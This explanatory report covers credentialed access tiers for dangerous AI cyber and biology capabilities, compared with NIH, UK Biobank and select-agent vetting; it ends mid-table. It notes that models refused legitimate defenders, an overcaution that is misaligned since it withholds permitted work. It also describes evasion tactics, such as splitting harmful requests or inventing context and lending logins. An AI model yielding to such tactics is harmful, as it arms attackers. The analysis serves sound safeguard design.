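# Vetting and credentialing users for tiered access to dangerous AI capabilities

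## What credentialed access is and which systems it can learn from

Credentialed access means that a provider opens something sensitive or dangerous only to people who have passed a check on their identity, employer or purpose. AI developers have begun to offer credentialed tiers of access to their models, which give users who pass such a check fewer refusals or stronger capabilities. The tiers so far concern cybersecurity and biology, where a very useful answer can also be hazardous.

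Custodians of genetic and health data have for years vetted the people who seek access, and so have the US agencies that oversee laboratories working with anthrax or Ebola virus. Both have published a good deal about how their checks work and where they failed, which the AI companies have had little time to do.

### Why the text of a request is not enough

Knowledge or a tool is dual-use when it can serve both protective and harmful ends. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code". The request could come from a programmer who maintains the code and wants to patch its flaws, or from an intruder who has obtained the code and wants to use those flaws to break in. Anyone can type "my", so the wording doesn't show which of them is asking.

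Biology has the same problem. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) starts with a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs to know this, but so does someone who hopes to alter a virus so that the immune system misses it. Wybitul argues that in this grey zone the harm depends on who is asking and why, which the question itself doesn't reveal.

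A developer who judges requests only by their text will therefore refuse some legitimate users and answer some attackers. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that earlier models had refused some of OpenAI's own cyber partners. Attackers can improve their chances by splitting a plainly harmful request into a series of mundane ones. Safety systems can try to infer the user's purpose from the rest of the conversation, but the user writes that too, and can invent a hospital, a job title or a deadline.

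Protein design tools are also hard to screen for dangerous outputs. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) point out in *Know Your Scientist* that the usual screen compares a designed sequence with known pathogens, so a sufficiently new design will pass. Current software also can't reliably predict whether an unfamiliar protein would be toxic. If nobody can tell whether the output is dangerous, they argue, the developer should check whether the user can be trusted. They model this on the know-your-customer checks banks use to verify who a customer is and what risk they pose.

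Wybitul sketches how such a check could work inside a chatbot. The developer sorts topics into categories and decides which credential each one requires. Basic biology requires none, gene-editing protocols require a verified identity document, and the question about viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. When a classifier detects that an answer falls into a restricted category, the system looks up the user's credentials and either releases the answer or explains which check is missing. An identity check costs under $2 per user. Wybitul estimates from Anthropic's usage data that even a crude version that restricted every question about pathogens would affect only about 0.85% of queries. Those queries would come mostly from people who study pathogens for a living, so the average understates the effect on them. Nobody had tested the proposal when Wybitul published it.

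A credential is evidence about a person, but a trustworthy person can still send a bad request or lose control of an account, so serious proposals also monitor requests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) combines a review of the user's identity and trustworthiness with a policy on acceptable uses, and adds enforcement to confirm that the user's queries over time match the stated intention. A credential also helps in judging requests, because a reviewer can compare them with the project the user declared. In an example from Feldman and colleagues, a researcher generates sequences resembling viral proteins. A reviewer can let the work continue if the researcher declared a project on influenza vaccines, but should look more closely if the declared project concerns mitochondrial genomes.

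### Data that users copy, material they hold, a service they query

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP), which manages access to genetic and health data from many separate studies. These are controlled-access data, which a custodian releases only to approved people for approved purposes. Under NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*, an applicant must be a permanent employee at roughly the rank of professor or senior researcher; graduate students and postdoctoral fellows may work on a project but cannot apply for access themselves. An official who can legally bind the institution co-signs the request, and a data access committee then decides whether it follows the rules and what the volunteers consented to. Approval lasts a year, and the researcher may download the files. NIH (2026), in a filing for the White House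 budget office, counted an average of 4,430 requests a year from 1,123 lead investigators. Applicants certify that they will not sell, pass on or re-identify the data, and when a project closes they attest that they have deleted them.

UK Biobank holds health and genetic information on about 500,000 British volunteers. It gives researchers de-identified data, with names and other direct identifiers removed, though it may still be possible to work out who someone is. According to a report by its Oversight Committee (UK Biobank, 2026), starting in 2012 approved researchers could download the data under a material transfer agreement, a contract requiring their institution to secure the data and delete them at the end. UK Biobank later built an online platform for analysing the data in place, and from mid-2024 it required nearly all researchers to use it. Researchers could still take their results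 away, and no output check (an inspection of files before they leave the platform) was in place when sellers listed volunteers' records on a Chinese marketplace in April 2026.

The Federal Select Agent Program controls access to select agents, the pathogens and toxins on a US list of those that could severely threaten human, animal or plant health, such as the anthrax bacterium and ricin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run the programme jointly. A laboratory applies by listing the agents, people, rooms and planned work, and inspectors visit before it becomes a registered entity, an organisation approved to hold select agents. Each person who seeks access also undergoes a security risk assessment, an electronic records check by the FBI. According to the programme's annual report for 2024, there were 230 registered entities and 8,902 approved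 people at the end of that year. During the year the FBI identified 18 applicants as restricted persons, whom US law bars from select agents. Feldman and colleagues cite the programme as a precedent for AI because it divides the work between federal law, which determines who is barred, and institutions, which control daily access.

In a credentialed AI tier, the user sends requests to a model on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and does not receive a file or a physical sample. OpenAI's and Anthropic's cyber programmes both work this way. The developer can log requests, block some of them, and withdraw access the same day.

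These systems differ most in how much control the provider keeps after granting access. NIH can end a researcher's permission, but downloaded files stay on the researcher's disks until someone deletes them, and making a copy for a friend leaves the original in place. A select agent is kept in a particular freezer, so inspectors can check the freezer's contents against the inventory. The entities that hold these agents must report anything missing, and in 2024 they reported nine losses and no thefts. The check is imperfect because microbes multiply, so a trace from a correctly counted tube can start a new stock.

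Of the three systems, a queried service makes it easiest to control the model itself. But once a working exploit or a protein design has reached the user's computer, the developer cannot recall it, just as NIH cannot recall a genome it has shared. An AI tier therefore combines a service with a copying system, because users query the model remotely but keep copies of its answers. UK Biobank's platform works in a similar way, which makes it a closer precedent for AI than the older download schemes.

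### The Five Safes as a checklist

The Five Safes is a standard framework for designing access to confidential data. The UK Office for National Statistics devised it in 2003 to describe its secure research facility, and statistical agencies, data archives and health researchers have since adopted it. Ritchie's *The 'Five Safes'* sets out the framework's five dimensions, each with a question. The right-hand column below gives the nearest equivalent for an AI service.

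| Dimension | Question about research data | Equivalent in an AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this use of the data appropriate? | Which tasks the tier permits, such as authorised testing of one's own systems, and which it bans |
| Safe people | Can the researchers be trusted to use the data properly? | Identity checks, proof of employment, professional certificates |
| Safe settings | Does the access facility limit unauthorised use? | A hosted model, strong logins, caps on the number of users, logging |
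| Safe data | Is there a disclosure risk in the data itself? | What this version of the model is able and willing to do |
| Safe outputs | Do the results reveal anything about individuals? | Checks on answers before they reach the user or the user's customers |

Ritchie wants planners to consider each question separately before asking whether the whole arrangement is acceptable. When they decide whether a use is appropriate, they should assume that suitable people and facilities can be found. Safety on each dimension is a matter of degree, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A statistics office might let anyone download a heavily blurred table but let only accredited researchers see the detailed records, in a locked room. An AI developer does something similar when it offers a cautious model to the public and a more permissive one to vetted security teams.

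The framework also helps make gaps explicit. Ritchie distinguishes irrelevant controls from relevant ones that the provider cannot apply. Vetting the users of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, belongs in the second group. Who uses these models matters a great deal, but their developer cannot check, and Feldman and colleagues accept that their own scheme does nothing in this case.

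Of the five safes, safe outputs is the hardest to apply to AI. *Five safes task execution service* describes secure research environments in which the data stay in place and the provider reviews results before releasing them. The reviewer can follow a fairly clear rule, which is to release averages and charts but not records of individual people. An AI developer has no equivalent rule, because a vetted penetration tester who asks for an exploit has a legitimate need for it even though it is dangerous. A filter that removed every hazardous answer would leave the special tier no different from the ordinary one. The developer instead has to judge whether an answer fits the approved purpose, which takes more judgement and is harder to automate.

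The Five Safes checklist does not specify how strict to be. Ritchie says that it organises decisions without making them. UK Biobank, for example, described its access policies as aligned with the Five Safes, including safe outputs, during the years when its platform had no output check. The framework also has no separate heading for auditing users, responding to a breach or deciding which countries' researchers may apply, all of which have caused problems in practice.

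### How vetting fails

A false acceptance admits someone who should have been kept out, such as a buyer of pathogen data behind a front institution. A false refusal keeps out someone who should have been admitted, such as a competent virologist whose country issues no certificate that the developer recognises. Leakage happens after a correct approval, when data, material or access passes from an approved user to someone nobody approved, which can happen simply because the user shared a password.

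Better screening won't solve all of these problems, though people tend to discuss them as if it would. Suppose 100,000 people apply for a tier and 20 of them mean harm. A moderate check that stops 15 of the 20 and wrongly rejects 5% of everyone else would admit 5 dangerous people and refuse about 5,000 legitimate ones. A stricter check that stops 18 of the 20 but rejects 15% of everyone else would admit 2 dangerous people and refuse about 15,000 legitimate ones. Whether the extra refusals are worth it depends on how much damage one attacker could do with the tier and how much defensive work the refused applicants would have done. Neither check stops an honest, correctly approved user from lending a login to a colleague.

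To reduce false acceptances, a provider can require documents that it can confirm with an independent source and check users again when their access comes up for renewal. To reduce false refusals, it can offer more ways to qualify. Wybitul suggests manual approval for researchers who cannot obtain the standard certificate, and Feldman and colleagues would let an institution sponsor an outsider and answer for that person's conduct. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. It also warns that approved users may still have individual requests for permitted work refused, so false refusals can occur even after a person has passed the check. To guard against leakage, a provider needs logins that are hard to share, limits on what leaves the system, and records of who did what. In two of the UK Biobank cases, an unregistered person had used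 a registered researcher's account, so closer scrutiny of the researcher's credentials would probably have made no difference.

These failures also differ in how easy they are to notice. Refused applicants know they were refused, and they complain. A false acceptance may go unnoticed until the harm is done, and a provider often learns of a leak only if what leaked turns up in public. A provider that responds to complaints will tend to loosen its checks, and one that has just had a public leak may tighten admission even though admission did not fail.

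Some cases are hard to classify, such as an approved scientist who personally misuses the access without passing it to anyone. The approval was a false acceptance if the scientist intended the misuse from the start, but the intention may have formed years later, in which case no check at the time of approval could have found it. Feldman and colleagues concede that slow, careful misuse by a genuine member of a genuine institution is hard to detect, and that no access control system fully solves it.

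## How AI companies admit users to restricted cyber and biology capabilities

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 alongside its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on its Preparedness Framework, its internal policy for deciding which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, but it added safeguards as a precaution, including classifiers to detect suspicious requests. It expected the classifiers to interfere with some legitimate security work, so it offered Trusted Access as a way around them.

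The programme has since changed its name, its tiers and several of its rules. Anthropic began with a much narrower release and in October 2026 opened tiers that look rather similar.

### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

By April, users could seek access to OpenAI's restricted cyber capabilities in three ways, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*. Individuals verified their identity on a web page, companies asked an OpenAI representative for team-wide access, and researchers who wanted the most permissive models applied for an invite-only tier.

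On 14 April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced further tiers, the highest of which gave access to a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI had trained this version of GPT-5.4 to refuse less and to reverse-engineer compiled software, which lets an analyst examine a suspicious program without its source code. At first, only vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers could use it. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 participating companies. Eight were banks or investment firms, and most of the rest were large technology or security companies. The US and British government institutes that test AI models also got access so that they could evaluate the model and its safeguards.

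GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May, for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses one published software flaw to show how the levels of access differ. A user asks for working code that takes advantage of the flaw, called an exploit, and a note documenting it. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers to write a scanner for vulnerable versions instead. With Trusted Access, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. The user then asks for a test against a live web address. GPT-5.5 declines even with Trusted Access, while GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack and tries it on the practice server.

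That last request, as OpenAI printed it, contains no evidence that the user owns the address. Any assurance that they do has to come from the admission process and the user's promise to attack only authorised systems.

In June, OpenAI's help page described Trusted Access as the "governance model" for Daybreak, the company's suite of cybersecurity products. On 10 August, OpenAI renamed the tiers Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) noted that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates from the leading models. The expansion came days after OpenAI delayed a forthcoming model, Astra, because the model had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

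### What Blue and Red unlock

A screening system outside an OpenAI model may block a user's request, or the model may refuse it because of its training. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) uses this distinction to explain the Blue and Red access tiers. Blue removed the outside screening from GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, but left the model's own refusals in place. Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to do better at some specialised tasks, such as finding previously unknown flaws.

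OpenAI measured the difference with an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, whose persistent refusals had annoyed security researchers.

Blue looks almost useless on this test because the test covers the kind of work OpenAI reserves for Red. It leaves out incident response, malware analysis and checking that a patch works, which are the reasons most defenders would want Blue. The test also counts how often a model responds, not how well it does the job. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits but worse at an open-ended task of finding vulnerabilities and writing them up, so much of what a Red user gains is permission to do restricted work rather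 than a more capable model.

The tiers now depend on the model as well as the user. The current OpenAI help page sets them out as follows:

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
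| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

Blue access therefore doesn't help with cyber work on the newest general models. Red access would, but only businesses can apply for it, although OpenAI has made exceptions for some individuals. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, released on 5 November, describes the most restricted model, which the company trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope a researcher sets. Even organisations with Red access need further approval to use it.

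Users in every tier may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell access or pass it on to customers. OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy also prohibits them from using otherwise legitimate techniques with malicious intent or beyond their authorisation. In May, OpenAI said that safeguards at the middle level of access would still block credential theft, malware deployment, attacks on third-party systems, and techniques for hiding in a network or maintaining access to it.

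Security vendors that want to build the models into their products go through a separate partner programme, which ITPro reported on in June. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reported that the partnerships announced in August included 16 major vendors. By September, partners were offering more than 35 products and services. The vendors' customers can benefit from a Daybreak model without applying to OpenAI.

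### How individuals and organisations get in

OpenAI requires individuals to have an eligible paid plan, a setting called Advanced Account Security and at least one physical security key before they can start identity verification. Applicants must be at least 18, and the programme isn't available in every region. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government ID check, know-your-customer checks and other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device. An outside company, Persona, carries out the verification, and OpenAI decides what access to give.

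The ID check connects a real person to the account, and the security key is meant to stop someone else from using the account later. A passkey replaces the password with a cryptographic secret, which many people keep on a phone or in a password manager that copies it between devices. OpenAI requires at least one passkey that cannot leave a physical key, and it verifies the model of the key when the user registers it. Such a passkey is much harder to steal with a fake login page. The rule protects better against theft than against lending, because the user could still hand the key to a colleague, or log in and let the colleague type.

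OpenAI introduced these requirements in stages. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models had to turn on Advanced Account Security. In August the company announced that every individual account would need a hardware key from 1 September. The OpenAI help page originally listed the same deadline but now gives existing users until 1 October. Users who stop complying can lose Daybreak access while keeping their ordinary ChatGPT accounts. To regain access, they must fix their security settings, verify their identity again and go through another review.

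OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or give applicants details of the checks behind it. The company has also corrected a technical fault in its verification process, after which it removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, apologised, and told their owners how to reapply. It didn't say how many accounts were affected or whether the fault had admitted people who should have failed.

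OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a different route for organisations. The organisation fills in an intake form, and Persona emails the organisation's contact to complete a "Know Your Business" check, the corporate version of a know-your-customer check. OpenAI then reviews eligibility and suitability, and approves the organisation for Blue, Red or both. Governments have their own application form. Red organisations must use single sign-on, so that staff log in through the employer's own system. Organisations that connect their software to GPT-6 Cyber must normally also give OpenAI the internet addresses their requests will come from.

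After approval, an administrator must still choose which employees or projects get access. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, users who sign in through ChatGPT must also turn on Daybreak before making a request. OpenAI may verify only the organisation and never ask an employee for ID, which leaves much of the screening of individuals to the employer.

OpenAI says it weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. The last criterion is hard to judge from outside. OpenAI's help pages explain each step of the process but don't list the certificates or work history that would qualify a team for Red.

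### OpenAI's biology programmes

OpenAI has treated biology as a high-risk area for longer than it has cybersecurity. In July 2025 it classified ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, as highly capable in biology. The safeguards on such models hindered some researchers with legitimate projects. OpenAI now has three programmes for these researchers, all aimed at institutions.

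OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. They must request an application from their account representative, and OpenAI considers their intended use and their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI's help page doesn't specify which controls are sufficient, so a laboratory can't tell in advance whether it qualifies. Admitted institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but OpenAI still blocks anything associated with weaponisation or other acute risks.

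Trusted Access for Biology Research has a public application form and covers OpenAI's mainline models. According to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an applicant must provide or confirm the following:

- a verifiable identity and affiliation, and authority to apply on the organisation's behalf;
- a biology research purpose that fits the institution's mission;
- policies on misconduct, with channels for reporting it;
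- basic controls against insiders, such as periodic reviews of who has access, separation of duties for privileged roles, and background checks where appropriate;
- a named person responsible for monitoring insider threats and overseeing use of the programme.

The organisation may use the models only for the activities in its approved application. These can include vaccine development, public-health work, genomics and supervised teaching. The organisation must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion without a refund.

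Applicants meet most of the security requirements by declaring that the controls exist, and a false declaration is a breach of contract. OpenAI may ask for documents before or after approval, but its terms don't provide for anything like the visit that federal inspectors make before a laboratory may hold anthrax. Doing without inspections is cheaper and faster for everyone, but it means OpenAI relies mostly on the institution's honesty.

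The third programme controls access to GPT-Rosalind, a model OpenAI built for biology, drug discovery and related medical research. heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind* reported that OpenAI at first limited access to qualified business customers in the United States, with Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the first partners. OpenAI directs organisations that need its most capable biology models to this programme.

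In May OpenAI added its Rosalind Biodefense programme. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026) describes one track for vetted outside developers, whose access OpenAI sponsors, and another for selected US government and allied partners. The developers work on tools for tasks such as early outbreak detection. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use the model in a platform that screens mutant enzymes, partly to characterise biological threats, which is work a public chatbot could hardly support freely.

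### Anthropic's route from chosen partners to open applications

Anthropic first released a comparable cyber model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 to about 50 partners in a scheme called Project Glasswing (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). There was no public application process. The partners used the model to scan their own code for vulnerabilities. In June Anthropic extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries.

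Anthropic chose partners largely by how much depended on their software. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* says the June group included power, water and telecom companies and healthcare providers. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

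Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Mythos 5.2 and the publicly available Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has stronger safeguards that block or limit work in risky areas, so admission to Mythos determines which safeguards apply to a user. Life scientists can apply through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval for cyber work does not relax the biology safeguards.

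The Cyber Verification Program had existed alongside Glasswing, but offered only reduced safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) added Mythos and divided the programme into three tiers. The current Anthropic page gives these terms:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it permits | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
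|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that reported flaws are real | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing (simulated attacks) and exploit development | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | 25 | None |

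Anthropic's basic identity check resembles OpenAI's and also uses Persona. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical photo ID and possibly a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number, and every applicant describes the security work they do.

Anthropic also requires evidence of competence for Red Team Access. A security firm can offer a recognised testing accreditation, full membership in an international forum of incident-response teams, or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without any of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent work sample or client reference. A company's own red team, the staff who attack its systems to test them, must name its leader and confirm that someone with authority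 over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee approval.

For Specialized Access, an applicant must also show that it has authority to test critical systems and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government. Glasswing members moving into this tier don't need new approval for current models, according to an October version of Anthropic's page.

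Applicants also declare that they have certain security controls. Defense Access requires multi-factor login and the replacement of API keys every seven days. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use the model, and anyone who copies it can use the model too, even if the owner logs in with a hardware passkey. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys in this tier and will require phishing-resistant login. The higher tiers already require phishing-resistant login, devices controlled by the organisation, and background checks on staff.

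Every tier prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference. Approval covers an organisation's own security work by default. A firm that wants to serve clients needs another approval for each service, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products in which customers can prompt the model themselves.

Anthropic also says it may turn an organisation away if it cannot confirm what the organisation does, or if it worries that a government could compel the organisation to share its access. It is more cautious with organisations that primarily serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass capabilities on or use them for other purposes. OpenAI lists defence and law enforcement organisations among Daybreak's users.

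### Broad access and narrow access

OpenAI calls its approach "democratized access". In its April announcement, it said it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted clear, objective criteria for access, such as identity verification, and more automation over time, so that small organisations could qualify as well as large ones. OpenAI also expected many providers to offer models with strong cyber abilities soon, some of them open-weight, and it wanted defenders to have the tools first.

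Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that Glasswing gave the makers of critical software time to fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached attackers. Anthropic considers direct access the riskiest arrangement because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harm. It sees much less risk in a product that returns only a patch or a security alert, so it planned to reach more defenders through security products that run Mythos in the background.

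A narrow release can protect many more people than it admits. If the maker of a widely used operating system fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people who could never have passed a check. But a narrow release does little for a water utility whose weakness is a badly configured network or old in-house software, since no vendor will find that. OpenAI's broader programme can help the utility directly, but it has to judge far more applicants, so it risks wrongly accepting more of them.

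The two strategies were always closer in practice than the slogans suggested. On the day of OpenAI's April announcement, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, observed that the company's best security tools still required an extra application, despite the talk of democratising access. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described both companies as converging on selective access. It pointed out that this lets them influence which defenders can use the most advanced tools, and so who has an advantage in the security business.

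The two companies' access policies have partly reversed since October. An independent researcher can apply to Anthropic for Defense Access and, if approved, use Mythos 5.2 with reduced cyber safeguards. The same researcher can get Daybreak Blue from OpenAI, but standard safeguards still apply on GPT-6.2 Astra, and the researcher cannot apply for Red. Anthropic's tier is not necessarily more permissive overall, because the companies draw the line between defensive and offensive work in different places. But the terms "broad" and "narrow" now describe how the programmes began better than how they work.

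### What the companies have counted

In April, OpenAI announced that it was scaling up to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. The most specific later figure is from its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), published on 3 September, which reported thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. One company can have several workspaces, which are shared team accounts, so the number of separate organisations may be lower. Anthropic's figures for Glasswing, about 50 partners and then about 150 more, suggest roughly 200 by the summer.

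These figures cover only people or organisations that were given access. Neither OpenAI's announcements and help pages nor Anthropic's pages on the Cyber Verification Program give the number of applicants, refusals or revocations. Anthropic says that high demand is slowing its Red Team reviews. OpenAI names partners in its biology programmes but gives no totals. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate what share of applicants the companies refuse or how often they revoke access.

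## Screening individuals: what a records check finds and misses

Each year the Federal Select Agent Program reports how many people it approved for work with select agents, how many it turned away, and why. AI companies so far do not publish such figures. The program's check on individuals, the security risk assessment, comes from a law that Congress drafted shortly after the anthrax mailings of autumn 2001, which killed five people and made 17 others ill.

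Before the law passed, fewer than half of laboratories ran background checks on staff with access to these agents, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program for Individuals Requesting Access* (2005). About 80% of commercial laboratories and research institutes ran them, but under 20% of state and university laboratories did.

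### From application to decision

A scientist must apply through a registered entity's Responsible Official, who answers to the government for the entity's compliance. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, this official requests access for the scientist and obtains an identifying number. The scientist then completes a form called the FD-961, which covers basic personal details, criminal charges, drug use, immigration status, mental health history and military discharge. The Responsible Official reviews and signs the form, and the entity sends it to the FBI with two fingerprint cards.

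Paperwork caused much of the early trouble. Of the first 9,720 applications, 41% had missing information or unusable fingerprints. At the November 2003 compliance deadline, 908 people with incomplete applications had to stop working with select agents. People with complete applications could get provisional access before the FBI had finished checking them. The FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024) still asks applicants not to list nicknames.

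FBI analysts run the fingerprints through criminal, military, immigration and Canadian police databases. They also search by name for arrest warrants, terrorism records, mental health records held by the Departments of Defense and Veterans Affairs, and earlier denied gun purchases. Some of these files are classified. Fingerprints connect the application to a particular person, much as a photo ID and selfie do for an AI company, but they also lead to any criminal record that person has.

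The analysts don't judge the applicant's character. They look for facts that match a list in federal law, which makes a restricted person of anyone who:

- is under indictment for, or has a conviction for, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison;
- is a fugitive from justice;
- unlawfully uses a controlled substance;
- is in the United States unlawfully;
- has a formal finding of mental incapacity or a commitment to a mental institution on record;
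- has a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces;
- belongs to or acts for a terrorist organisation;
- falls under a bar that depends on nationality or on ties to certain governments.

Some of these categories are broader than they look. The rule on convictions depends on the sentence the crime could carry, so someone who never went to prison can still be a restricted person. The FBI counts marijuana use within the past year as unlawful drug use, even in states that have legalised it. The mental health category is narrower. It requires an official finding or a commitment, so a person can have years of psychiatric treatment without meeting it.

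The FBI reports its finding to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture, which decides whether to grant access. The current regulation, eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, requires them to refuse a restricted person. They may also refuse someone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorism, involvement with a violent organisation or spying for a foreign power, and may refuse anyone if public health and safety require it.

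Approval lasts at most three years, after which the holder needs a new assessment. In the meantime, the FBI receives an automatic notice if police arrest the holder, but it gets no notice of behaviour that doesn't lead to an arrest or some other official record.

A refused applicant has 180 days to appeal in writing, must give a factual basis, and remains restricted during the appeal. Of the first 20 appeals, the FBI upheld its decision in 14 and reversed it in six. An applicant with a felony conviction could win by persuading a state or local government to expunge it, which removes the legal bar but does not change what the person did.

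The assessment is different from a security clearance, although the Defense Department argued in 2003 that the two were similar enough for 400 cleared employees to skip it. An interagency group refused because the law allowed no such exemption. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General then compared the sources that investigators used for each:

| Source | Security risk assessment | Top Secret investigation |
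|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints and national criminal records | Yes | Yes |
| FBI headquarters' classified files | Yes | No |
| Foreign terrorist tracking records | Yes | No |
| Veterans Affairs mental health records | Yes | No |
| Credit, employment and education checks | No | Yes |
| Interview with the applicant | No | Yes |
| Personal and professional references | No | Yes |

The assessment usually took 45 days or less and covered some databases that clearance investigators didn't routinely search. It could find an old conviction in another state. But nobody spoke to the applicant or to anyone who knew them, so it could not find a grievance, even one that everyone in the laboratory had noticed.

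### Why a low refusal rate says little

In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program granted 4,210 approvals. Of that year's 18 restricted persons, seven were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three used drugs unlawfully, one had a formal mental health finding, and one was under indictment. None was restricted for terrorism. Four of the 18 appealed, and none succeeded. Between 2015 and 2023, the number of restrictions ranged from 10 to 30 a year.

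Of the 4,228 approvals and refusals combined, about 0.4% were refusals. This isn't quite the share of people refused, because the approvals include renewals and can count one person more than once if they work at several sites. Double counting probably has a small effect, since there were 9,225 active approvals for 8,902 people at the end of 2024, a difference of less than 4%. Renewals may matter more, because those applicants had already passed at least once. The refusal rate for newcomers could be well above 0.4%, but the published total doesn't separate first-time applications from renewals.

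The restriction rate has been low since the beginning. The FBI had completed 12,982 assessments and restricted 72 people by the end of 2004, and had completed 88,536 and restricted 500 by July 2024, a rate of about 0.6% at both dates.

The check may work by discouraging unsuitable people from applying. The grounds for refusal are public and the form includes direct questions about them, so someone with a disqualifying conviction has little reason to submit fingerprints. By the end of 2004, applicants or their employers had withdrawn 1,080 requests, 15 times the number the FBI refused. Some may have withdrawn because they expected to fail, though others had probably changed jobs or no longer needed access.

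The applicants may also have been low-risk to begin with. Most have specialist training and an employer willing to put them forward, and the employer may already have rejected anyone with an obvious problem. In that case the check would find little even if it were very good.

But a check that failed to identify dangerous people would also produce a low refusal rate. Someone who plans to steal a pathogen but has a clean record, a valid visa and a real job would pass. The number of refusals shows only how many people met the legal criteria for refusal, not how many applicants intended harm or how many of those the criteria caught.

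Suppose the 4,228 decisions in 2024 each concerned a different person, four of those people intended to cause harm, and the check catches 20% of such people. On average, it would stop 0.8 of the four and admit 3.2. The other 17.2 of the 18 refusals would fall on people who were legally barred but had no harmful plan. The table compares this check with one that catches none of the four and one that catches them all, keeping the total at 18 refusals.

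| Share of harmful applicants caught | Harmful applicants refused | Other applicants refused | Harmful applicants admitted | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 18 | 4 | 0.43% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 17.2 | 3.2 | 0.43% |
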